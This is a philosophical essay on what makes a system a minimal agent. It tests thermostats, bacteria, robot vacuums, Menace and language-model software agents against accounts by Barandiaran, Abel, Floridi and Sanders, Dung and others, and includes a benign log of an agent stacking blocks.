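Perhaps a minimal agent's goal has to be its own. A householder, not the thermostat, chose the thermostat's target of 20 °C. Franklin and Graesser never settled what makes an agenda a system's "own". Barandiaran and colleagues look for the answer in survival. A bacterium has to find food or die, so finding food matters for the bacterium itself, whereas a thermostat continues to exist even if the room freezes.

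They begin with a description they hope is uncontroversial: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to a goal or norm, in an environment. (For simple systems they use "goal" and "norm" interchangeably.) They turn this description into three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. They consider each condition necessary for agency and the three together sufficient.

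### A boundary of its own

Individuality means that a system marks itself off from its surroundings. A gas in a container does not mark itself off, because the container determines where the gas ends. A "workplace" consisting of a table, a lamp and a computer does not either, because it is one thing only insofar as people find it useful to treat it as one. Screws hold a clock together, but what belongs to it as a clock still depends on what people use it for. If every boundary needed an observer to draw it, the observer's own boundary would need another observer, and so on without end.

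A living cell avoids this problem by making the membrane that encloses it. The membrane keeps the cell's chemicals together, and their reactions produce more membrane.

### Diving and falling

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the active party in its interactions with its surroundings. A system can be the active party without supplying the energy. The wind carries a gliding bird, which steers with slight movements of its wings, but gliding is still something the bird does. Rosenblueth and colleagues defined activity by the source of the energy, so they had to class such flight as passive.

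One could instead use statistics to check whether changes in the system regularly come before changes in its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues object with the example of two people going over a cliff, one diving into the sea and the other falling. Only the dive is an action, but gravity and the air govern both descents except for a split second at the edge, so statistics would hardly distinguish them without a large number of nearly identical cases.

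Their own test is whether the system modulates the interaction, meaning that it changes the conditions under which the interaction takes place. Let S be the state of the system and E the state of its environment. Each affects how the other changes:

dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E).

So far neither side is special. But F and G also depend on background conditions, such as whether the diver has rock under her feet. If p is one of these conditions, the system modulates the interaction when, for some stretch of time,

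change in p = H(S),

so that the change depends on the system's own state. The diver's leg muscles take her from standing on rock to falling freely. Gravity does the rest, but it did not make that change. The bird does something similar when it tilts a wing.

A cell undergoing passive osmosis does not modulate anything. Water crosses its membrane because the concentrations on the two sides differ, and the cell does nothing to alter this. The thermostat arguably meets the condition, since its state determines whether the heater is running. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the person building the model often chooses what to treat as a background condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable.

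### Tremors and kittens

A Parkinson's tremor comes from within the person's body, but it is not an action. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, it lacks a norm, which is something the system can succeed or fail in meeting. A cell, for example, can fail to get enough food. The law of gravity is not a norm in this sense, because planets cannot fail to obey it. Normativity also requires that the norm come from the system's own organisation, so an observer's judgement that the system is doing well is not enough.

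Meeting a norm does not make something an agent either. When a cat pulls her kitten close to warm it, the kitten's temperature stays within the range it needs to survive, but the mother is the one acting. These are their verdicts on five cases:

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits |
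| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the bacterium is an agent here. The verdicts apply to particular interactions, so the kitten can still be an agent when it crawls.

### The definition, and Moreno's minimal agent

Barandiaran and colleagues describe a kind of organisation that would meet all three conditions. An agent is "an autonomous organization capable of adaptively regulating its coupling with the environment" according to norms that come from what it needs to survive. "Autonomous" means that the system is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and makes at least one other possible. Any process cut off from the network would tend to run down. "Adaptively" means that the changes the system makes help keep some of these processes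 going.

Adaptive regulation is necessary because many things maintain themselves without being agents. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) discusses tornadoes and the convection cells that form in a liquid heated from below, which help to sustain themselves while energy flows through them. A candle flame also helps to sustain itself by melting the wax that feeds it, but it does nothing different when the wax is about to run out. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) attributes a similar point to Ezequiel Di Paolo. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had described living things as "autopoietic", or self-producing, and Di Paolo objected that a system could produce itself and still have no way of compensating when conditions worsened.

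*On Minimal Autonomous Agency* (Moreno, 2018) distinguishes the simplest known agent from the simplest that could exist, natural or synthetic. According to *Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell* (Militello, 2019), Moreno's minimal agent combines a network that produces itself, such as a metabolism, with a regulatory subsystem. The subsystem responds to conditions around the system by adjusting what the system does to its surroundings, so that the effects help maintain the whole.

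The regulatory subsystem must be "dynamically decoupled" from the self-producing network. *Biological regulation* (Bich, Mossio and colleagues, 2015) uses this term for a dedicated subsystem whose activity does not simply follow the processes that produce and maintain the organism. For example, a bacterium can tumble less often without first building its membrane faster. Moreno requires both the network and the regulator, which rules out a flame, because it has something like a self-producing network but no regulator, and a thermostat, because it regulates but has no such network.

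Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) point out that sensing and moving are part of the metabolism in the simplest organisms. The same organisation therefore both builds the body and acts on the surroundings. In a robot, these processes are separate because a factory builds the body and the program only moves it.

Whether a bacterium is an agent when it swims may depend on what controls its swimming. Barandiaran and colleagues describe one whose swimming depends on its metabolism. Another bacterium might swim towards a certain chemical whether or not it can digest it. It would be following a fixed rule from evolution, much as the thermostat follows a fixed rule from its designer. In a footnote, Barandiaran and colleagues say that if a subsystem regulates by a fixed norm, whatever state the system is in, it acts as an external constraint on the system. Taken strictly, this would mean that some living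 cells are not agents when they swim, even if swimming usually keeps them alive.

### The argument from borrowed goals

The account leads to an argument against counting present machines as agents:

1. An agent must have goals of its own.
2. A goal is a system's own only if the system's continuation depends on meeting it.
3. A thermostat or robot continues to exist whether or not it meets its set point.
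4. So its goal belongs to its users, and it is not an agent.

Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system that only optimises a function fixed from outside is not a model of agency. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* (Farnsworth, 2018) requires an agent to have both a self-maintaining organisation and an internal goal, and finds that so far only organisms have both. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) links an organism's ability to act for its own reasons to its ability to maintain itself.

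Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) state the conclusion most bluntly in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, where they write that when machines seem to act, the agency is that of the people who made them. They ask whether an AI system or its creator would judge if the system's action had succeeded. They also argue that what an organism does is inseparable from what it is made of, whereas software is independent of its hardware. This last point does not follow from the three conditions, which concern how processes depend on each other and do not specify what those processes are made of.

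### A robot vacuum that charges itself

A robot vacuum stops if it doesn't reach its charger before its battery runs out, so its continuation seems to depend on meeting a goal after all. A defender of the argument can reply that the vacuum still exists after it stops, and its owner can get it working again by recharging it, even a year later. A starved bacterium falls apart, and feeding it can't restore it. Barandiaran distinguishes systems that need a constant flow of energy to exist from "conservative" structures such as rocks, which last without doing anything. He treats robots as a special case of the conservative kind and adds that they need people to design them and keep them in existence.

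This reply is good but not decisive. Some bacteria form spores that lie dormant for years and revive when conditions improve, so a living thing can stop and restart. The definition also concerns processes rather than lumps of matter. The vacuum can drive only if it has charge, and it gets charge only by driving to the charger, so each process would run down without the other. Taken literally, then, the definition seems to count driving and charging as a small self-sustaining network, which the vacuum maintains by heading for the charger.

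Requiring a system to make and repair its own parts, as Moreno's minimal agent does, would exclude the vacuum, which cannot fix its own wheels. But it would also give up much of the generality that Barandiaran and colleagues gained by deliberately not tying agency to metabolism.

Even if recharging is the vacuum's own goal, cleaning is not, because the vacuum would run just as well on a filthy floor. It would then be an agent while heading to the charger but not while cleaning, although it steers in much the same way in both cases. Owners throw away vacuums that don't clean, so whether a vacuum keeps running also depends on cleaning, but only because of the owner's decision and not because of anything the vacuum does to maintain itself.

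### Acting against survival

A hunger striker may die because she keeps to her goal. If a goal is a system's own only when the system's continuation depends on meeting it, then her goal is not her own, although few goals are more clearly a person's own. The problem also arises in less extreme cases. Tomczyk notes that writing a book, watching a film or voting does not directly serve any goal of the body. Other animals raise the problem too, since many salmon swim upriver to spawn and then die.

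Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that a system maintains more than its own survival, since they allow for norms that come from keeping up habits, coherent behaviour or psychological stability. A hunger striker who gave in might save her body but damage her identity as a person with certain convictions. This answer is plausible for her but less so for someone who dies pulling a stranger off a railway line, because the rescue ends both his life and his identity.

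The answer also makes it easier for machines to qualify. Some habits last only because people keep acting on them, and a reinforcement learner in training might have similar dispositions. Barandiaran and colleagues welcome this possibility. They think robotics has a chance to produce agency in a strong sense through self-maintaining behaviour rather than metabolism.

A defender of the argument could also weaken its second premise, so that an agent needs only some goals on which its continuation depends and can then adopt others. The hunger striker would qualify, since she has spent most of her life eating when hungry. But something other than survival must then make her refusal to eat her own, perhaps the fact that she accepts it and directs her behaviour by it. The defender would have to explain why a machine that had never needed to survive could not have a goal of its own for a similar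 reason.

### Groups, and people with machines

Tomczyk argues that a system can meet the three conditions without being alive as a whole. One of her cases is a person using a device, such as a smartphone, for a mental task. If the person and the device continually affect each other, she argues, they form a single system with its own boundary, activity and values. She grants that the human part is what meets the conditions.

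That concession seems to undo the argument, because the person and the phone may solve a problem together but do not keep each other in existence. The person goes on living without the phone, which can last for years in a drawer.

Groups are better candidates. A company is not a living thing, but it sells goods to pay the staff who make them, and it goes bankrupt if too little money comes in for too long. According to Tomczyk, John Mingers objects that a self-producing system must produce its own components, whereas groups do not produce their members, who can join and leave as they like. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had treated communications as the components, each of which gives rise to others. Mingers replied that Luhmann did not explain how communications arise from the people who make them.

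The objection is weaker against Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, because that definition treats an agent's components as processes. A company's selling, paying and hiring do sustain each other, but living people carry out all three. The example therefore shows only that an agent need not be alive as a whole, not that agents could exist without life.

The account also becomes less definite once it allows groups to count as agents. Tomczyk reports Fred Cummins's observation that if we treat the cat and her kitten as one system, the source of the kitten's movement is inside that system. The pair then meets all three conditions.

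Computer simulations may provide an example of self-maintenance without living parts. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* (2025) concerns self-maintaining patterns in cellular automata, grids of cells that follow simple local rules. A pattern that adjusted its interactions with the rest of the grid to stay intact would have its own existence to lose, since it could dissolve while the computer kept running. If this counts as self-maintenance, the argument from borrowed goals rules out thermostats but not all machines.

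### Where a goal comes from

The argument is weakest when it relies on who made the machine, because where a goal came from does not settle whose it is. People get their hunger from evolution and many of their ambitions from their parents. If a daughter takes up the violin because her father wanted a musician in the family, the goal can still become hers. A torpedo also steers by its goal now, whoever installed it. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda contrasts "constitutive" accounts, which base agency on an organism's self-maintaining organisation, with "dynamical" ones, which look at how a system behaves over time. Someone who took the dynamical view could recognise the torpedo's goal without asking whether the torpedo maintains itself.

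Barandiaran and colleagues have a better defence, which does not depend on where norms come from. They accept that social norms come partly from outside the individual. But the individual internalises these norms, and succeeding or failing to meet them affects the individual, for example by changing their standing with others. A bacterium that swam away from food would soon die, but if the thermostat's room stays cold, only the householder is worse off. Turning the dial down to 10 °C does not harm the thermostat either, because the old setting was no better for it.

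Flint took it as a hint of agency if a tiny change could replace a system's goal, but here it counts against the goal being the system's own. The two ideas are compatible because turning a thermostat's dial shows both that something inside the thermostat specifies its goal and that the thermostat has no stake in what that goal is.

The thermostat does lack something the bacterium has, but it is less clear that the missing thing is agency. A reinforcement learner's policy changes when it fails, so failure affects the learner even though it doesn't affect its survival. Butlin argued that a history of learning gives the learner's actions a non-arbitrary standard of success. One reason to tie norms to survival comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Barandiaran and colleagues quote. He held that existing is itself the goal of a metabolism, because an organism has to keep doing something to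 exist. This explains well how a norm can arise without anyone setting it, but it does not show that a system's norms cannot arise in any other way.

### Living agency or agency in general

Barandiaran and colleagues offer their definition as one of minimal agency, and hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. But Soto and Sonnenschein hold that only cells can show minimal agency. They exclude viruses, which cannot act without a host cell, and ecosystems, which contain agents but are not agents themselves. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (2024) defines agency as an organism's own activity in maintaining its life functions. This definition excludes lifeless machines whatever they do, so it is not evidence that machines are not agents.

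Moss (2024) describes a range of agency concepts that the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguished. The minimal concept requires only that the force behind an action be internal, and the maximal one requires a prior intention. Concepts that involve norms fall in between, as do the three conditions.

Among the standard cases other than language models and software agents, only the bacterium clearly meets the conditions, and even that depends on how it steers. The reinforcement learner and the chess program fail them, although both produce their outputs because of what those outputs lead to. Their lack of a stake in survival is a reason to deny that success is good for them, but not to deny that they select their actions.

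The account is therefore more convincing as a theory of living agency than of minimal agency. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) use "living agency" to mean agency in which things can go well or badly for the agent. The account explains why starvation is bad for a bacterium in a way that a cold room is not bad for a thermostat. A minimal agent must guide its behavior by a goal, but it need not benefit from reaching that goal.

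## Whether agency is a yes-or-no fact about a system

Several verdicts on the thermostat have depended on how we describe it. It supplies its own energy if we count the boiler as part of it, and it would adapt to a heater that cools if we count its designers. Abel and colleagues argue that no account of agency can avoid such choices. They start from the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed, divide them into four, and reason roughly as follows:

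1. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal.
2. Where a system's boundary lies depends on which of many plausible boundaries we choose.
3. Whether it is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we include.
4. Whether it has a meaningful goal depends on how we separate meaningful goals from empty ones.
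5. Whether it adapts depends on which changes in behaviour we count as adaptation.
6. So whether it is an agent depends on all four choices.

They call the four choices together a reference frame. In their view, the question "is the thermostat an agent?" has no answer until someone specifies the frame.

### Four choices about a thermostat

We have to decide what belongs to a system before we can judge whether it is an agent. We might count only the box on the wall as the thermostat, in which case its output is an electrical signal, or we might include the heater, in which case its output is heat. The same problem arises with a person who uses a stick both to push things and to feel for them, because the stick could count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Abel and colleagues take this example from the physicist Niels Bohr.

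Abel and colleagues cite a result by Nan Jiang that a learning program's best policy can even depend on where the boundary is drawn. Suppose a program walks along a cliff, and one time in ten a random number generator replaces its chosen step with a random one. If the generator is inside the boundary, the stray steps are the program's own mistakes, and the best policy is to avoid them and take the short path along the edge. If the generator is outside, the stray steps are part of the environment, like gusts of wind, and the best policy may be to keep away from the edge.

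The source of an action depends on which variables we consider. Abel and colleagues base this premise on Kenton and colleagues' finding that the choice of variables affects which things count as agents. For example, if we record only the room's temperature and whether the heater is on, the cold room seems to be the source, and the thermostat seems only to pass the effect along. If we add the set point, the thermostat seems to contribute something, because in a room at 18 °C a thermostat set to 20 °C turns the heater on and one set to 16 °C does not. If we also include the householder who sets the dial, the source seems to be outside the thermostat again.

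Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice about goals with a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 °C. We could say that its goal is to set the temperature to 20 °C, and its behaviour would always fit that goal. We could also say that a rock has the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. Since every behaviour fits some goal, as the constant reward function showed, we need a rule for excluding the empty ones. If a goal must improve our predictions, the broken thermostat has none, because knowing that it always outputs 20 °C is already enough to predict everything it does. A more permissive rule would still count setting the temperature to 20 °C as its goal.

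A thermostat turns the heater on at 18 °C and off at 21 °C. It adapts if any change in output in response to an input counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in its rule counts, because it always switches at the same two temperatures. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. They also cite their own earlier theorem that any policy can count as adaptive or not, depending on which changes in behaviour we treat as meaningful.

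### Whether the conclusion follows

A critic could object that moving the boundary only picks out a different system, and so does not show that any one system's agency is relative. Abel and colleagues grant that the boundary may differ in kind from the other choices, but reply that their argument rests on all four choices.

There is also a logical gap, because a combination of relative properties need not itself be relative. For example, whether a train is moving left or right depends on which side of the track you stand on. But the train is not moving both left and right at once from either side, so whether it has that combination of properties does not depend on where you stand.

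Abel and colleagues can close most of this gap by assuming that we can vary the four choices separately. We could then start from any frame in which a system is an agent and change one choice so that it fails, so every agent would be a non-agent in some other frame. But their broken thermostat seems to fail in every frame. They define adaptivity by whether, and how far, a system's inputs influence its outputs. The broken thermostat's output never changes, so it isn't adaptive in any frame, however generous we are about its goal. We would still have to choose a frame to judge it, but we would reach the same verdict in all of them.

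Some systems may also count as agents in every reasonable frame, depending on what makes a frame reasonable. If only changes in a system's most basic rule count as adaptation, then a mouse that learns where the cheese is does not adapt, because its way of learning stays the same. People don't adapt either, for the same reason. A frame in which nothing adapts cannot help us distinguish agents from other things, and neither can a frame that accepts a constant reward as a goal, since everything has that goal. These are good reasons to reject both frames, and they don't depend on taste.

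The mouse looks like an agent in all or nearly all of the remaining frames. Other choices of frame may change what the agent consists of, such as whether it includes a person's stick, without changing whether there is an agent. The thermostat's status does vary, because reasonable people can include or exclude its designers, and can count a change in its output or only a change in its rule.

### Relative but not arbitrary

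Abel and colleagues call the choices that make up a frame arbitrary, but a property can depend on arbitrary choices without being a matter of opinion. A passenger sitting on a train has a velocity of zero relative to the seat and 100 km/h relative to the track. Anyone can check either figure, and adding 100 km/h to the first gives the second. Other facts, such as whether two trains collide, are the same in every frame. If agency is like velocity, "the thermostat is an agent" is incomplete until we name the frame, just as "the passenger is moving at 100 km/h" is.

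The comparison is imperfect because physics has exact rules for converting between frames. Abel and colleagues have none yet and leave a mathematical definition of frames to later work. There are also good reasons to reject a frame in which nothing adapts, whereas the laws of mechanics give no reason to prefer the seat to the track.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), another formal account, measures agency relative to several choices, including what counts as outside the system and how many steps ahead to look for the effects of its actions. It argues that these choices are part of specifying what is under study, so the dependence on them is not an arbitrary observer effect. It compares systems only when the choices match. This requirement is modest but useful, because it rules out crediting a thermostat with its designers' ability to adapt while judging a spoon without its designers.

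A rule for choosing frames could bring more agreement. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could become a rule that selects the frame with the most power to predict or explain. Under that rule, the broken thermostat would not have a goal. Some cases would remain unsettled, since a householder and an engineer may predict a working thermostat equally well in different frames. Someone could also ask why the choice should depend on prediction and not, for example, on what a system needs to survive. Abel and colleagues accept that it is unclear which rules are defensible. But people who agree on a rule, for whatever reason, will reach the same conclusions when they apply it to the same evidence.

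### The regress argument

Barandiaran and colleagues object to letting an observer set the boundary, because that observer's own boundary would need a second observer to set it, and so on. In support, they quote Hans Jonas, who held that a living thing's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject", whereas people give an artefact its identity. A clock in pieces on a repairer's bench, for example, is still the same clock because its owner remembers it and regards it as one.

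The regress begins only if nothing is a separate thing until somebody describes it, and frame-dependence does not imply that. A train has a velocity relative to the track even if nobody measures it, because a frame is a possible way of describing things, whether or not anyone uses it. Similarly, an observer can be an agent relative to a frame that no second observer has adopted, and she can also apply that frame to herself.

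The argument does work against the view that observers create agency. Cummins (2014), in *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*, emphasises that the concept of agency is closely tied to the nature of the observer and the framing of the observation. If this meant that the observer makes the thing an agent, we would need to know what made the observer an agent. His main concern, though, is that people will misunderstand claims about agency unless the observer's role is explicit, and making it explicit leads to no regress.

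Even if the regress argument fails, a boundary that a system makes for itself can still guide our choice. A cell's membrane gives us a better reason to draw the line there than a centimetre further out. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, look for something similar in a system's goals. To separate a system's own organisation from an observer's interpretation of it, they try to base agency on a loop within the system's dynamics. The loop arises through "internal coarse-graining", in which the system, not the observer, groups its detailed states into fewer, broader ones. This would be a reason to prefer some frames to others, although anyone looking for the loop in a real system would still have to decide what to record.

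### A noughts-and-crosses machine

Two decades earlier, Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, had made agency relative to what they called a level of abstraction, meaning the set of features that an observer records. At a given level, an agent has to be:

- interactive, so that it can respond to a stimulus by changing its state;
- autonomous, so that it can change its state without a stimulus;
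- adaptable, so that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

One of their examples is Menace, a machine that Donald Michie made from matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses. It plays first and has a matchbox for each of the roughly 300 positions it can face. Coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves, and a bead drawn at random decides the move. By symmetry, there are only three different opening moves, a corner, an edge or the centre. If the first box starts with one bead for each, Menace opens in the centre with probability 1/3. If it does so and wins, three more centre beads are added, which raises the probability to 4/6, or 2/3. A draw adds only one, for a probability of 1/2, and a loss removes the original bead. The other boxes used in the game change in the same way, and after enough games Menace stops losing.

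Floridi and Sanders judge Menace at three levels. An observer who sees a single game finds it interactive and autonomous but cannot see it adapt, so at this level it is not an agent. An observer who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, so at this level it is an agent. An observer who also sees inside the boxes finds that Menace only adds and removes beads by a fixed rule. The apparent change in its rules is only a change in its state, so at this level it is not an agent.

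The last verdict is hard to accept. Opening the boxes shows how Menace improves, but Menace improves in the same way when they are shut. If a neuroscientist could follow every connection in a child's brain and found that they changed by fixed rules, the same reasoning would imply that the child does not adapt. The problem seems to come from defining adaptation as a change of rules. That definition also made it unclear whether the thermostat that reverses its own rule has changed its policy. If we say instead that a system adapts when the results of its earlier outputs change its later ones, Menace adapts whether or not we can see the beads. The observer of a single game has too little evidence to tell whether Menace adapts, rather than evidence that it does not.

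*Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, a companion paper by Floridi and Sanders from the same year, shows how different views can be combined. If someone can see only which column of a chessboard each piece is in, a rook moving up its column seems to stay still, and a bishop's move looks like a rook's move sideways. Someone who sees only the rows misses different things. Neither is wrong, and they can recover the whole game by combining what they see.

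An example in the same paper suggests that the three conditions are too weak. Floridi and Sanders describe a swinging pendulum as autonomous if we ignore gravity and resistance. It becomes adaptive once we take account of air resistance, and interactive once we also notice the whistling sound it makes. They do not call the pendulum an agent at that point, but it meets all three conditions. None of the conditions requires a goal, which the pendulum most obviously lacks.

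Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that Floridi and Sanders's notion covers anything that changes its environment, even an earthquake. "Agent" would then mean no more than "cause". This objection is not quite fair, because the earthquake qualifies only at a first, very abstract level. Floridi and Sanders introduce the three conditions to get beyond that level, though the pendulum shows that the worry remains.

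### More or less of an agent

Agency could also come in degrees, which is a separate matter from being relative. Height comes in degrees, but it does not depend on who is looking. Whether a tree is in front of a house depends on where you stand, but it is not usually a matter of degree.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives one reason to think that goal-directedness comes in degrees. Their mouse, which goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, scores 0.19. A mouse that did so 50% of the time would score zero, and one that did so 51% of the time would score about 0.0002. If the 80% mouse is goal-directed and the 50% mouse is not, we have to draw a line somewhere between them, and no point in that range stands out.

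Dung doubts that a single scale is enough. He describes agency along five dimensions and gives examples of things that have at least a minimal amount of each.

| Dimension | What it measures | Minimal examples |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states and keeping to them despite disturbances | All living beings; a chess engine |
| Autonomy | Starting its own behaviour, and learning about the world instead of relying on built-in knowledge | All animals; a reinforcement learner that plays games |
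| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | All animals; goal-directed robots |
| Planning | Planning over long periods, with a learned sensitivity to instrumental value | Intelligent animals such as scrub jays; reinforcement learners |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons that the system can reflect on | Humans; perhaps intelligent animals |

On this account, one system is more of an agent than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Otherwise, each may be more of an agent in some respects. For example, a game-playing reinforcement learner is better than a thermostat at learning and planning, but it acts only in a virtual world, which Dung counts as low efficacy. The thermostat heats a real room without anyone's help, so neither system is more of an agent overall.

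Such cases could be common. If two systems' scores on the five dimensions were independent and never tied, the chance that one system scored higher on all five would be 2 × (1/2)^5, or 1 in 16. Real scores are probably correlated, since Dung expects planning to increase with general intelligence. Still, a question such as "is a bacterium more of an agent than a chess program?" may have no answer except a list of the dimensions on which each scores higher.

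Some of the scores are open to dispute. Dung says that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, have diminished agency because they lack efficacy. They have lost most of their power to change the world, but they can still form and pursue goals as well as anybody, so efficacy may partly measure a system's circumstances rather than its agency. Dung also follows Butlin in requiring planning to be learned, so a hand-written chess program scores zero for planning even if it looks twenty moves ahead. It would be more natural to score what the program can do now and record separately whether it learned to do it.

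Longin also rejects a simple division into agents and non-agents, but he arranges kinds of agency on a single scale with distinct steps. The broad notion of Barandiaran and colleagues is at the bottom, and Davidson's narrow one, which requires intentions, beliefs and desires, is at the top. Longin argues that every AI system qualifies as an agent under the broad notion and none does under the narrow one, so neither can describe how AI systems differ from each other.

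He makes the lowest step easier to reach than Barandiaran and colleagues intended. He counts a programmed task, such as reducing errors, as enough to meet the condition on norms, although he also says that the system must generate its own norms. If it must, most AI systems do not reach even the lowest step.

Longin suggests a "minimal theory of mind" for the middle of the scale. Psychologists proposed the idea to explain how young children and apes keep track of what others are doing. A creature with this ability notices what another's movements are aimed at and registers where the other last encountered an object. It expects the other to act as if the object were still there. So if someone moves a toy while its owner is out of the room, a child without a full concept of belief can still predict that the owner will look in the old place. Longin thinks ordinary AI systems lack this ability,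 but that future systems combining learning with explicit reasoning might have it.

Keeping track of others' goals seems an odd requirement for being more of an agent. It is a social skill, and an animal that lived alone could plan and learn very well without it. Longin also mentions animal agency as a possible middle step, which requires a body, some form of subjectivity and elementary intentional states. A system might have either kind of agency without the other. The scale would then have two branches in the middle, which is a reason to prefer several dimensions, as Dung does.

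### What a necessary condition can still mean

If agency is relative, a necessary condition has to hold within each frame. "An agent must have a goal" then means that any system that is an agent in a reasonable frame also has a goal by that frame's standards. Similarly, in physics, a train overtaking another on a parallel track must be going faster in the same direction. Their speeds might be 100 and 80 km/h relative to the platform, and 20 and 0 km/h relative to the slower train, but the condition holds in both frames.

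A counterexample must therefore stay within one frame. Suppose a thermostat counts as an agent only when we include its designers, and fails to adapt only when we leave them out. Then it is not a counterexample to the claim that agents must adapt.

Even if agency comes in degrees, a necessary condition can set a minimum. Dung holds that a system with no goal-directedness at all is not an agent. A robot that chose all its movements at random would start its own behaviour and change its surroundings, but without a goal, he argues, it would not be independent in any sense that matters. His other four dimensions describe what kind of agent a system is once it has a goal. Whether a system meets the minimum is then a yes-or-no question, although there will be borderline cases close to it, where any exact cut-off is a convention.

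The condition that the results of a system's outputs must help explain why it produces them also survives in this form. A chess program meets it whether or not we include the programmer, because the program itself compares where its moves could lead. A thermostat meets it only if we include its designers, who knew what heaters do. That is a complete answer about the thermostat, and there need be no further fact about whether it really meets the condition.

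## Language models and the software agents built on them

The answer for a language model, like the answer for a thermostat, depends on what we count as part of the system. People who ask whether "the model" is an agent may mean any of four things:

- The frozen network, which only gives next-word probabilities. Its weights, the numbers that determine its output, no longer change.
- The chat assistant, which picks a word using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the reply is complete. It keeps the conversation so far, so earlier messages affect later replies.
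- The software agent, which also lets the network issue commands to tools and adds the results to the text.
- The training process, which sets the weights in the first place.

Training usually has at least two stages. In the first, a procedure adjusts the network's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each next word in a large collection of human writing. Keshet points out in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) that the network always continues the real text at this stage rather than its own guesses. Developers then typically use reinforcement learning to reward good answers or completed tasks.

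### One task, step by step

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a software agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code around the model. The harness writes the model's prompts, carries out its commands and keeps track of the task. It repeats a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing without needing a person to guide each step.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, include logs of very simple software agents at work. In one, Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks:

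1. The program described the task and the available commands, such as measuring a block or stacking one on another. It warned that measurements were noisy.
2. The model wrote that it should measure every block, and gave the command to measure block a. The program added the reading, 9.68 cm, to the text and ran the model again. The next three readings were 7.92 cm for b, 8.15 cm for c and 10.43 cm for d.
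3. The model wrote that d and a seemed tallest and that it would check them. The new readings were 8.89 cm for d and only 7.08 cm for a, which was less than c's. The model measured both blocks twice more.
4. After ten measurements, it picked up d and stacked it on a. The tower was 19.07 cm high, the best possible.

The network was continuing a text throughout, but its commands had effects, and the results became part of the text it continued next. A software agent that fixes code goes through the same cycle, with files and tests in place of blocks.

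In another log, the model corrected an error but then departed from its own plan, which was to put block a in one tower and blocks b and c in the other. The environment sometimes replaced a command with a random one, and when the model tried to pick up a, it got b. It put b down and picked up a, but then stacked a on c. This left b alone as a tower of 5.1 cm, whereas the shorter of the two planned towers would have been 8.9 cm.

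### The conditions applied

| Condition | Frozen network | Chat assistant | Software agent | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction by feedback | No | Only through the user | Yes | Yes |
| A goal predicts it better than a rule does | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Borderline |
| Sensitivity to the effects of its actions | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, in reinforcement learning |
| Selection of outputs for their results | Depends on its training | Depends on its training | Probably | In a thin sense |
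| Internal model of those results | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Only one small step ahead |
| Self-maintenance | No | No | No | No |

A software agent uses feedback to correct its behavior, as readings and error messages change its next command. A chat assistant gets such corrections only when a user objects to a reply, and the network alone gets none. The training process has a separate feedback loop that compares each prediction with the correct word and changes the weights to reduce the error.

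Whether a goal can predict the bare network's output depends on what counts as a goal. "It aims to continue the text plausibly" is much shorter than a list of the network's weights, but MacDermott and colleagues doubted that a goal about a model's own text would be informative. The software agent is an easier case because "it is trying to build the tallest tower" predicts its commands and refers to something outside its text. The training process follows a fairly short rule, so it is borderline for the same reason as the thermostat.

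Whether the network selects its outputs depends on how it was trained. In next-word training, its guesses never change the text that follows, so it fails Butlin's condition for the same reason as the image classifier. In reinforcement learning on whole answers, an early word gets credit for the good ending it led to. A network trained this way meets the condition, even after training stops. A software agent may also qualify by looking ahead, if it writes out several options, compares them, and the comparison determines its command. The text alone cannot show whether the comparison does so.

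A criterion that counts the chess program as an agent because it looks ahead cannot easily exclude the training process. At each step, training calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the error, then makes the changes that reduce it. This is a form of looking ahead, though only by one very small step.

None of the four maintains itself. As with the robot vacuum, how long a software agent keeps running is its owner's decision.

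### Adapting while the weights stay fixed

Suppose somebody swaps two commands, so that "archive" deletes files and "delete" archives them. A software agent that checks the folder after each command can notice that a file is missing and use the other command from then on. Its weights haven't changed, which leaves open the question of whether its policy has.

If the policy takes the whole text so far as its input, then only the input changes as the text grows, not the policy. But as with the thermostat that reverses its own rule, this reasoning would also count against a reinforcement learner. Anyone who accepts that the learner adapts needs a better reason to exclude the software agent.

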